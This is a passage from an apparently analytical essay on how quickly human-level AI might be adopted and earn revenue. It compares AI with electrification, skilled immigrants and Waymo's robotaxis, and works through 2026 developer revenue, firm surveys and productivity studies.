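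David found that the use of motors to drive individual machines grew by 26.2% a year relative to total factory power between 1899 and 1914, and that computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. He warned that the match was probably a coincidence. He thought the history of electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a productivity surge would follow, or when.

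The most important objection is that early users can gain from a technology before the gain appears in national statistics. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, collected records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and found that productivity and output rose at factories that electrified, relative to those that didn't. Better managers may have electrified first, which would exaggerate the effect. Fiszbein (2020) and three co-authors partly avoid this problem by using the distance to early hydroelectric plants, which a factory's managers had little control over. They find that electricity quickly raised output per worker and that organisational changes soon followed.

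A technology can bring its users rapid gains while national statistics stay flat for decades. Suppose a factory produces 25% more after it converts. If 2% of factories convert each year, national factory output grows by only an extra 0.5% a year, which is easy to miss among booms and recessions. If 10% convert each year, it grows by an extra 2.5%. The early owners do at least as well in the slow case, because fewer of their rivals have the same advantage.

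Suppliers can also earn money early, since customers pay for equipment before they learn to use it well. Devine's figures imply that American factories had about 15,000 horsepower of electric motors in 1889, less than half a million in 1899, about 4.6 million in 1909 and 15.6 million in 1919. Most of that growth came before the productivity surge. Businesses likewise bought computers in huge numbers during the years when Solow saw no sign of them in the productivity statistics. Motor sales are therefore a better guide than productivity to how soon an AI developer might earn revenue, but they aren't especially encouraging, because motors still had less than 5% of the market sixteen years after the first electrically driven factory machine.

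## Whether a system that can do a whole job avoids the delay

Factory owners had to learn how to use electric motors. An AI system that could do a whole job might learn for itself how a factory works, which a motor couldn't do. If so, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly the system would pay, and hiring a capable new employee might be a better comparison.

### The skilled immigrant

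One forecaster has argued that AI is unlikely to transform the economy within 50 years, for three reasons. Most technologies take decades to spread. People have probably overestimated how widely current methods will work, much as earlier researchers overestimated what chess-playing machines would lead to. Regulators may also slow AI down, as they slowed nuclear power. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* is less pessimistic. Its author guesses that AI will take decades to spread, because each transition has been faster than the one before. Farming took thousands of years and industry took centuries.

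A critic replied to the forecaster that the argument fits almost any technology, including smartphones and reusable rockets, so it can't justify 50 years in particular. Anyone who had made the argument 40 years earlier would now have to expect the transformation within ten years.

Byrnes objects to comparing AGI with ordinary technologies, which need people who know how to use them and people who decide to use them. If an AGI did nearly every part of a job better and more cheaply than a person, it could fill an existing role, just as a highly educated immigrant finds work in weeks. It could also start companies, build factories and invest the profits in more companies, without waiting for an existing firm to adopt it.

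The comparison with immigrants suits some jobs better than others. A sceptic in an online discussion of it asked whether the typical immigrant settles into the economy within weeks. Newcomers can soon support themselves with odd jobs, but very few are running an important trading desk at JP Morgan within months of arriving, and those few had strong reputations before they came. Doctors who move abroad may need years to get a new licence, although they already know medicine. So even people with all the necessary skills can face long delays before they do well-paid work, which an expensive early system would need to do to cover its cost.

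Developers will also probably sell systems that can do most of a job before they have one that can do all of it. That may shorten the delay before firms adopt the complete system. A firm that uses the weaker version will already have signed a contract, completed a security review and connected the software to its files. To upgrade, it might only have to select a newer model from a menu, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild the factory to get the full benefit of electric motors.

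### Replacing work instead of improving it

A technology that replaces workers can spread much faster than one that helps them. An artist may spend decades mastering Photoshop and gradually become more productive, but a client can switch from artists to an image generator in an evening. One website owner describes asking artists about decorative capital letters, which might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months. Once image generators were good enough, he dropped the idea of hiring anyone that night. He would never have paid an artist for the ten letters he later made for a Halloween design, which visitors see for only a few hours a year.

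He compares this to colonial settlers who arrived in wagons and built a town very quickly, displacing the people who already lived there. They didn't wait for an existing town to grow rich at 2% a year.

But decorative letters are about the easiest case. The owner could judge each one at a glance, a bad one would have harmed nobody, and he needed no licence or confidential records. A company that wanted to replace its auditors would have none of these advantages.

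### Patel's explanation for slow uptake

Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which quotes Byrnes on immigrants, argues that a human-level system would spread as quickly as a good employee finds a job, so slow uptake suggests that current systems aren't at human level. Firms hire people constantly, even though they can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. Patel thinks a human-level AI would be much easier to hire. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb what other copies had learned there, and a firm that had tried one copy would know what to expect from the next. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he expects firms would spend trillions on such a system.

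Patel thinks the main thing current AI systems lack is the ability to learn on the job. A biologist once told him and an AI researcher that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that, but another laboratory would need a different model because each prepares slides in its own way, and each of the biologist's other small tasks would need its own model too. A person learns all of these tasks from a few corrections. Patel expected developers to make real progress on this by 2030 and earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

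Low sales alone can't show that Patel is right, because slow adoption would also produce low sales. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's tasks is a better test, because Epoch AI had little reason to delay using a model that met its standard. No model met it, which supports Patel's view of the models available in late 2026. The trial is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital would adopt a model that did meet the standard, because Epoch AI doesn't treat patients or need a licence to write reports.

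A new employee also benefits from arrangements that employers have developed over centuries, such as references, contracts and rules about who pays for mistakes. Few of these exist for AI systems. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* compares AI to Star Trek technology that has landed in the backyard. People must still work out how to combine it with everything else they do. The paper predicts that AI will spread faster than electricity did, but says that new technologies usually take longer to spread than even well-informed observers expect.

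However, a developer could reach $100 billion a year even if employers didn't hire AI workers very quickly, since that takes only one million worker-equivalents at $50 an hour. If 15% of the world's 30 million software engineers leave their jobs each year, employers have 4.5 million vacancies to fill. The developer could earn the $100 billion if its AI systems filled about 22% of one year's vacancies, and no employer would have to dismiss anyone.

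### Which causes of delay would remain

Several of the obstacles that held back motors and computers would largely disappear. One was that owners had already paid for their old equipment, whereas employers pay for labour as they use it. Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year, an AI system that does the same work costs $40,000 including checking, and the employee is entitled to $50,000 in severance pay. The employer saves $60,000 a year, which covers the severance pay in ten months. If the employee leaves voluntarily, the employer owes no severance pay. Firms would keep their buildings and software, but a system that can use ordinary computer programs can work with those.

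Staff would also need less training, because they could give the system instructions as they would a colleague. But if the system doesn't learn from experience, someone has to write down every local habit and exception and keep the document up to date, and staff would have to learn how to do this.

A firm could also put off redesigning its processes and still save a lot. Early factories that replaced a steam engine with a motor saved only fuel, which made up no more than about 3% of their costs. Salaries are a much larger expense for most office-based firms. If salaries make up 60% of a firm's costs, and AI does half of the salaried work at a third of the price, total costs fall by 20% even if everyone else works as before. Reorganising around very cheap labour might save far more, but the firm could do that later, after the developer had started earning money.

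Human-level ability helps much less with access to private knowledge. A firm may be reluctant to send its records to an outside developer, and contracts or privacy law may forbid it. A lot of knowledge also exists only in employees' heads. Employees usually have good reason to share it with a new colleague, because a competent one makes their own work easier, but they have good reason to withhold it from an AI system they expect to replace them.

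A buyer could establish a system's reliability faster than a person's, at least on short tasks. The buyer has to see about 3,000 tasks in a row without a serious error to be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one task in 1,000. An employee who does ten tasks a day would need 300 working days to complete that many, while 100 copies of a system working at the same pace would need three. If checking each task costs $60, the trial costs $180,000, but the result applies to every copy, whereas a firm can't use one employee's good record to judge the next person it hires.

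Two things limit this advantage. Each new model needs a new trial, and developers release new models every few months. Some mistakes, such as an error in a bridge's design, also take years to appear, and running more copies doesn't make them appear sooner. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification rather than intelligence becomes the main limit on growth.

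**Liability.** Copies of an AI system can be harder to insure than people, even if they make no more mistakes. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1% chance per year of making an error that costs $100,000. The firm should expect about ten errors a year, costing $1 million in total, and in most years the cost will be between $400,000 and $1.6 million. Now suppose the firm uses 1,000 copies of one system, and there is a 1% chance per year that a shared flaw makes every copy commit the error. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but the firm or its insurer has to be able to pay $100 million at once.

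Human-level ability doesn't give a system a licence to practise law or medicine, but a licensed person can use it and sign the result. If checking a contract takes a lawyer a fifth as long as writing one, the lawyer can sign five times as many. The developer can therefore sell the system before the law changes, but the number of lawyers limits its sales.

Rules can also change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much as electricity and the internet did, and slowly in high-stakes fields because of safety concerns (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also consider what people could do about the obstacles (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They sort views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many heads of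 AI companies expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People at the opposite extreme treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. If discovery took four years and trials took six, instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to six. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. If these changes cut the trials to three years, the total would fall to three. They also criticise bans on legal advice from AI, and people's resistance to self-driving cars that are safer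 than human drivers.

### Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, already has a system that does most of a driver's job. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. In November, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

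That is still a small business by the standards of AGI. At an assumed fare of $20, half a million rides a week would bring in $520 million a year. If each car gives 20 rides a day, Waymo needs about 3,600 cars for this, and it would need almost 700,000 to bring in $100 billion a year. The developer of an AI remote worker doesn't have to add vehicles to grow, because it can run new copies on chips already in data centres.

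Waymo has also expanded cautiously. It did not offer freeway rides in California until November 2025, after years of driving autonomously on freeways. A year later it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo then stopped offering driverless rides on freeways altogether. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo satisfies the department that it has fixed the problem.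 Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars still serve city streets, and it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

A gap in the cars' abilities contributed to this, along with regulation. Similar incidents in May had led Waymo to stop freeway rides and make changes. It brought the rides back gradually from late July, but its cars then drove into construction zones again. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction zones, and its overall safety record looks excellent. But an average crash rate can look very good even if the cars handle one rare and dangerous situation badly, and a regulator has reason to care about that situation before it causes a death.

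The suspension also shows that a weakness shared by all copies of a system can interrupt a developer's income. Police may stop a human taxi driver who enters a closed road, but other drivers keep working. After a few of Waymo's cars entered closed roads, the company lost its freeway business in five areas. A developer with a million copies of one system in accountants' offices could lose far more because of a single type of error.

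Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's crash figures are hard to interpret because its software and cars keep changing. He also thinks people expect robots to do better than humans, and that driverless cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" for the service to expand. The service still needs some human labour, because remote staff help when the cars run into problems.

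Waymo found some of these problems only after it had opened freeways to passengers. *Lab vs. Life* reads Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that this happens at every stage, so each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It says programming may be an exception, because developers can improve much of a system's programming skill in a laboratory. An early human-level system might therefore be ready for programming years before it was ready for work where the important mistakes happen only in real use.

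### A million copies and a million workers

A million copies of one AI system would all have the same strengths and weaknesses, unlike a million new workers, who would bring a wide range of skills. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses this difference to explain why AI could outperform people on many tests and still change the economy very little.

In the paper's main example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its staff's average scores. A firm of coders has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. Each person's weakness matters less in the mixed firm, even though nobody's skills have improved. Copies of one model can't offset one another's weaknesses in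 this way.

The size of a firm matters too. Larger firms can divide up the work more finely, but their staff spend more time in meetings and lose information as they pass work along. Imas and colleagues represent this with a coordination score:

*output per worker = competence × gain from dividing work × (1 + number of workers)^(coordination − 1)*

In the example, the gain from dividing work approaches 5.75 as the firm grows. If coordination is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, and output per worker is highest at

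*best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1*

Coders and writers score 0.75 at coordination, so their best firm has six people. Two coordinators score only 1 at coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. When each joins a different firm of six specialists, the best firm size rises to seven, and each firm produces 13 units per person.

Suppose an AI system matches the average person working alone, with a competence of about 1.7 and a coordination score of 0.78. Its best team has seven copies, but by the formula they produce only about 4.9 units each, so the human firms stay in business. Their staff still lose income, because a copy costs 1 to run and developers can add as many as they like, which pushes the price of a unit down from 0.30 to about 0.20. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, says that the specialists' wages fall by 30% in this scenario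 although everyone keeps their job. Imas, in his own summary, likewise expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

This result depends on what "average" means. An AI system with a competence of 1.7 is as good as a coder who has to do their own writing, but much worse at coding than a professional coder. A system as good as a competent employee in each job would score 9 for both skills. Even with the same poor coordination, each copy in a team of seven would produce about 26 units, twice as much per worker as the human firm, so working in teams would protect humans much less against such a system.

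Improving coordination would have a smaller effect until coordination reached the threshold of 1. The figures below use the paper's formula and hold competence at 5.

| Coordination score | Best number of workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 24.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| Above 1 | no limit | keeps rising with size |

Going from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best firm 29 times as large but only doubles what each worker produces. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so one huge AI firm could take over a market. Coordination may therefore decide whether AI eventually transforms the economy, as Imas and colleagues argue. But an early system could earn a lot without it if it was good enough at individual jobs. Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'", so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

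Current systems seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70%. OpenAI researchers ran thousands of agents on mathematical problems and found that training them together easily led them to work separately instead of dividing up the task. 新智元 reports that the output of AI teams grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so 100 agents would produce 9 to 23 times as much as one. However, some of the studies date from 2025 and tested much weaker models than those now on sale.

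The claim that people's skills vary enough to have this effect rests partly on an experiment by Imas and colleagues, who tested 100 people in six subjects, including mathematics and economics. According to 新智元, pairs chosen for complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs, and a person's score in one subject hardly predicted their score in another. The second result needs repeating, because psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. An employer could combine models from several developers, which might give an AI team some of the variety it lacks.

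The paper also suggests that a long wait could end suddenly. If AI systems join existing firms and slowly become more competent, they replace people gradually. But if their competence stays the same and they get better at coordinating, the specialists can keep their jobs until AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and then lose them all at once. Anyone looking only at employment before then could easily conclude that nothing was happening.

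### New firms run by AI

AI-only firms would avoid some of the delay that affects existing firms. They would have no staff to retrain, no old processes to redesign and no managers whose jobs are at risk. Waymo took a similar route by running its own taxi service instead of waiting for taxi companies to buy driverless cars, though it still needed permits, vehicles and willing passengers.

Legal standing may be the easiest requirement to meet. An AI system can't simply open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name, but a person can own the firm, take responsibility for it and let the system do the work. Markets in which AI agents deal mostly with one another would need more than this. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys the open questions about which institutions they would require.

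A firm that sells remote services would also need little capital. Compute for ten worker-equivalents at $10 an hour costs $200,000 a year, compared with $1 million for ten employees at $100,000 each, and the firm can rent the chips as orders arrive. A drug company or factory run by AI would still need laboratories or machinery, and investors would have to trust it with the money.

Finding customers is harder. A bank that won't let an AI system see its records is unlikely to show them to a new accounting firm with no human accountants. So far, start-ups built around AI have reduced their staff more often than they have eliminated it. 新智元 reports that they have 25% fewer employees than comparable start-ups.

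Even if new AI-run firms grew rapidly, they would take time to produce large revenue for the AI system's developer. Suppose founders start 10,000 such firms, each with $1 million in sales in its first year, and their sales triple every year. If the firms spend a fifth of their sales on the AI system, its developer earns $2 billion in the first year and $6 billion in the second, and doesn't pass $100 billion a year until the fifth. Using the system to fill vacancies at existing firms could bring in revenue sooner, because those firms already have customers.

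New firms might still speed up adoption elsewhere by threatening established ones. An insurance company can delay for years if its rivals do too, but not if an AI-run competitor offers the same cover for 20% less. But fast growth could also provoke resistance. *Homeostatic AI Progress* argues that the faster firms deploy advanced AI, the more economic and social friction they create, which then slows further progress. Accountants would have more reason to demand a licensing law if they lost their clients to an AI-run firm within a year rather than over twenty.

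## Testing the estimate against revenue, adoption and productivity

If current AI systems lack some ability that most jobs require, developers' revenue should jump when a better model comes out and level off between releases. If the systems are already good enough and firms are slow to adopt them, use of an unchanged model should keep rising for years, as the use of electric motors did. If cost is the obstacle, customers should buy much more after a price cut. If chips are scarce, developers should be paying extra for hardware.

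Revenue up to late 2026 fits the first prediction best, though the last also explains some of it. Surveys of ordinary firms are much more consistent with slow adoption.

### How fast revenue has grown

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to publish its accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that third-quarter revenue rose to $16.96 billion from $1.38 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from leaks. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that its third-quarter revenue almost tripled in a year. The first-quarter figures below are calculated from later totals and growth rates.

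| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Change | OpenAI's revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | $5.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +144% | $6.7 billion | +18% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | +47% | $10.0 billion | almost +50% |

Anthropic counts the full amount of its sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If those companies kept 20% of each sale, Anthropic's revenue would be about 10% lower by OpenAI's method, but still well ahead of OpenAI's.

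Both companies also quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees. A busy month can inflate the result. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, while its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives earlier run rates, which readers can use to calculate how growth has varied.

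| Period | Run rate at start | Run rate at end | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2024 | $87 million | $1 billion | 25% |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $9 billion | 20% |
| January to May 2026 | $9 billion | $47 billion | 39% |
| June to September 2026 | $47 billion | $71 billion | 11% |
| October 2026 | $71 billion | $81 billion | 14% |

In an online debate in May 2026, some participants argued that a few more years of growth like this would require something close to AGI, so the growth was a sign that AGI was near. A critic replied that any trend gives absurd results if extended far enough. A sandwich chain that kept growing by 15% a year would eventually outgrow today's American economy, but its growth wouldn't be a sign that it was about to invent AGI. The critic asked what would cause the trend to continue, and offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate wouldn't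 reach $125 billion by the end of 2026, roughly where the trend pointed. Reaching that from October's figure would require growth of 24% a month in November and December.

Cautious forecasts have also done badly. The same critic cited a leaked company projection of about $150 billion for 2029, which is less than double the run rate of October 2026. But Anthropic warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

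Together the two companies took in $27 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year. That doesn't yet meet the $100 billion threshold for an immediate payoff from an early human-level system, because the threshold counts only spending beyond what earlier models brought in. If GPT-6 Astra was such a system, as Huang and Brockman believe, its two years began in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of that month and still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below what the company had expected. September's figure may already include some early sales of Astra, but two flat months are still a poor start if buyers were expected to rush in.

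### Better models, lower prices and scarce chips

*Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Azhar concludes that new models seem to be the key to growth. The figure alone doesn't prove that, because it would be the same if customers switched to each new model without spending more. It does show that existing customers upgrade within months, which factory owners who bought motors in 1900 did not do.

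OpenAI's recent history is better evidence that quality matters. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for its newer models and its products for businesses. Growth then stopped, and Forlini reports that this was at least partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. One early tester said he didn't recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. If slow adoption were all that held back sales, OpenAI's revenue should have kept rising in October and November as more firms started using its existing models.

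But customers may only have switched from a weak model to a rival's. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October while OpenAI's hardly moved, so the two companies' combined sales were still growing. A plateau at one company is better evidence about competition than about whether AI as a whole is good enough.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, was about 900% in September. If that figure covers all customers and the same period as the quarterly accounts, those customers' spending rose ninefold while total revenue rose twelvefold, so they provide about three-quarters of today's revenue. In that case, most of the growth came from firms that had already adopted AI and then found far more for it to do. They may have needed the year to learn how to use it, or been waiting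 for models that could do the work.

Lower prices explain less of Anthropic's growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, 52% more than in the second quarter. Prices were therefore only about 3% lower on average, which is unlikely to have made customers buy 52% more.

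OpenAI's price cuts were larger, by Dina's account, but they coincided with new models and a bigger push into agents, so nobody can isolate the effect of the cuts. Programmers' choices are better evidence. Azhar told the economist Paul Krugman that when he visited about a dozen Chinese AI laboratories in 2026, he found their engineers using Anthropic's Claude for coding, although Chinese models were much cheaper (Krugman (2026), *Talking With Azeem Azhar*).

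Quality and cost are hard to separate completely, because a better model fails less often and may need fewer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 a year at the low end of their range. At that rate, it falls by about a third every three months, which a customer might see as a price cut even if the price per token never changed.

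Anthropic also seems to have run short of chips. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion, more than a quarter of its revenue, on short-term compute commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Some of that compute may have gone to research. But a company with too few customers would have little reason to pay extra for compute at short notice, so Anthropic's 2026 sales probably understate customers' demand for its models.

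### Revenue and the wage bill

Patel expected employers to spend trillions of dollars on a human-level system, so the natural comparison is what they pay people for knowledge work. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and labour earns about half of it. Knowledge workers are a minority of the workforce but earn more than average, so $35 trillion a year is a reasonable guess at their total pay.

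Total spending on AI is harder to find than one company's revenue, because a dollar that a customer pays OpenAI may also appear in Microsoft's accounts when OpenAI pays for servers. Azhar's team removed this double counting and estimated that spending was running at $150 billion a year at the end of May 2026. He called this American spending, but then said that only $60 billion of the $90 billion spent in the previous twelve months was in the United States, so the $150 billion appears to be worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added roughly $57 billion to their combined run rate, which suggests that the total is now about $200 billion, or 0.6% of knowledge workers' pay.

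AI could be doing more than 0.6% of knowledge work, because the same revenue pays for more work if AI costs less than the people who would otherwise do it.

| Price of AI work, compared with the human wage | Human work that $200 billion would buy | Share of knowledge workers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $200 billion | 0.6% |
| One sixth | $1.2 trillion | 3.4% |
| 3% | $6.7 trillion | 19% |

The bottom row is surely too high. The 3% comes from Redwood Research's calculation for successful runs on software tasks, but customers also pay for failed attempts, idle conversation and work they would never have hired anyone to do. The middle row is closer to Korinek and colleagues' estimate that AI did about 1.4% of all American work in mid-2026. If AI work did sell for a sixth of the wage, it could replace all knowledge work for about $6 trillion a year, so even then developers' revenue might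 never come close to the wage bill.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how much customers benefit. Azhar spoke to about 30 finance businesses in New York. All of them planned to spend more on AI the next year, but none could point to an improvement of even a tenth of a percentage point from what they had already spent. They may be learning something useful or just copying their competitors. Chatbot users, by contrast, may get about twelve times as much value as they pay for, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

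Large sales also do not mean large profits. Dina reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations, after making $974 million in the previous quarter.

### Why software came first

Some of the fastest growth was in programming. In mid-2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. Futurum Group reports that the agent was bringing in $1 billion a year within six months, and later more than $2.5 billion.

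Part of the explanation is that code can be checked quickly. A programmer can run the tests, read the error message and send the agent back to try again within a few minutes. An agent can also start work by reading the project's files, which contain the product itself, its history and often the reasons for past decisions. A sales manager's most important information may not be written down, such as that a customer sounded annoyed on the phone.

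Programmers can also build whatever an agent is missing. If it can't reach a database, a programmer can write the connection that afternoon, whereas an accountant has to ask the IT department. Azhar told Krugman that software developers in Silicon Valley designed these tools around a programmer's workday. His own research doesn't fit that pattern, and he often has to ask a model what it could do for him.

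He has nevertheless built an agent that reads his calendar, his library of papers and his notes for a book, and takes requests by WhatsApp. He calls the results "sublime" when it works, but it breaks every four or five days and sometimes disappears for six or seven hours. Few insurance offices would tolerate that, though a programmer might if the tool is easy to repair.

Programmers won't keep all of these advantages to themselves. Software companies can build connections and ready-made agents for accountants, and Azhar expects start-ups that fail to sell a general-purpose agent to turn to particular trades. For now, large companies build a lot of their own AI tools because they can't buy what they need. Azhar compares them to Henry Ford, who couldn't order the equipment for his Highland Park factory because nobody made it yet.

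Easy checking is harder to reproduce in other kinds of work. Some office tasks are easy to check, such as matching invoices to payments, where the totals should agree. There is no such test for merger advice, and the client may not find out for years whether it was good. If ease of checking matters most, AI should spread next through routine financial and administrative work, and reach consulting, management and much of law later, even though consultants and lawyers are paid more.

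Overall AI revenue is misleading because software is such a large market. If the world's 30 million software engineers cost an average of $50,000 a year, their pay comes to $1.5 trillion. The $200 billion that customers now spend on AI is 13% of that. AI companies could therefore earn several times their present revenue from programming alone, even if accountants and lawyers worked much as before. Today's systems are far better at programming than at most other office work, so their sales can't show how quickly employers would adopt a system that was competent at everything.

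### Any use and heavy use

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, about 4% had used it to produce goods or services. By the autumn of 2025, nearly 10% had. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18% around the start of 2026. Part of that rise came from the new wording, since a bakery that used a chatbot only to write a job advertisement could now answer yes.

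*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, February 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau's figure is much lower, partly because it counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 30,000, and most firms are small. But the executives reported using AI themselves for an average of only an hour and a half a week, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

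Heavy use is even rarer. More than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 had brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. The United States has about six million firms with employees, so even if all 11,900 customers were American firms, they would be only about one in 500. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each.

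Surveys that count users can therefore make adoption look almost complete when it has barely begun. Azhar told Krugman that half of American companies had to electrify before productivity rose. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did 1.4% of work. This is the closest equivalent to the share of factory power that came from electric motors, which was at a similar level some time before 1899.

People who expect slow adoption would predict this pattern, but a gap in AI's ability could also produce it. A manager who tries a chatbot, finds that it can't do most of her job and keeps using it for emails would also report an hour and a half a week. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks suggests that the gap in ability is real. But a better model wouldn't remove the constraints that Azhar also points out. A marketing manager in a large company has to follow rules, work with other teams and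 stick to the company's plans, while the owner of a barber's shop can change anything he likes.

### Gains inside firms

The best studies compare similar workers with and without AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Beginners gained the most. The most experienced agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

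*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports on experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a coding assistant to a random subset of 4,867 developers, and those who got it completed about 26% more tasks, though with a wide margin of error.

METR got the opposite result in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced programmers to do a total of 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

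METR ran a second experiment with newer tools later that year. Returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. Many programmers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thought the real gain was probably larger. The programmers' employers hadn't reorganised anything between the two experiments, so the change probably came mostly from better tools and more practice with them. This supports the view that ability was the main obstacle in programming.

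A large gain on one task can be a tiny gain for the whole firm. Suppose programmers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI lets them write 26% more code an hour. They save about 6% of their working time. If programmers account for a tenth of the firm's wages, the saving is 0.6% of the wage bill, before the cost of the AI. That would be hard to detect in the firm's results, even if the programmers found the AI very useful.

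Studies of whole workplaces do find little effect from AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations with official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours worked. In the survey of executives, those at more than 80% of firms said that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

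All of these studies tested systems older than those on sale in late 2026. The Danish data end in 2024, before agents could do several hours of programming on their own. The studies are good evidence that assistants of that period helped with particular tasks, but an agent that takes over a whole project could have a very different effect, because nobody has to stop and read each suggestion.

### National productivity figures

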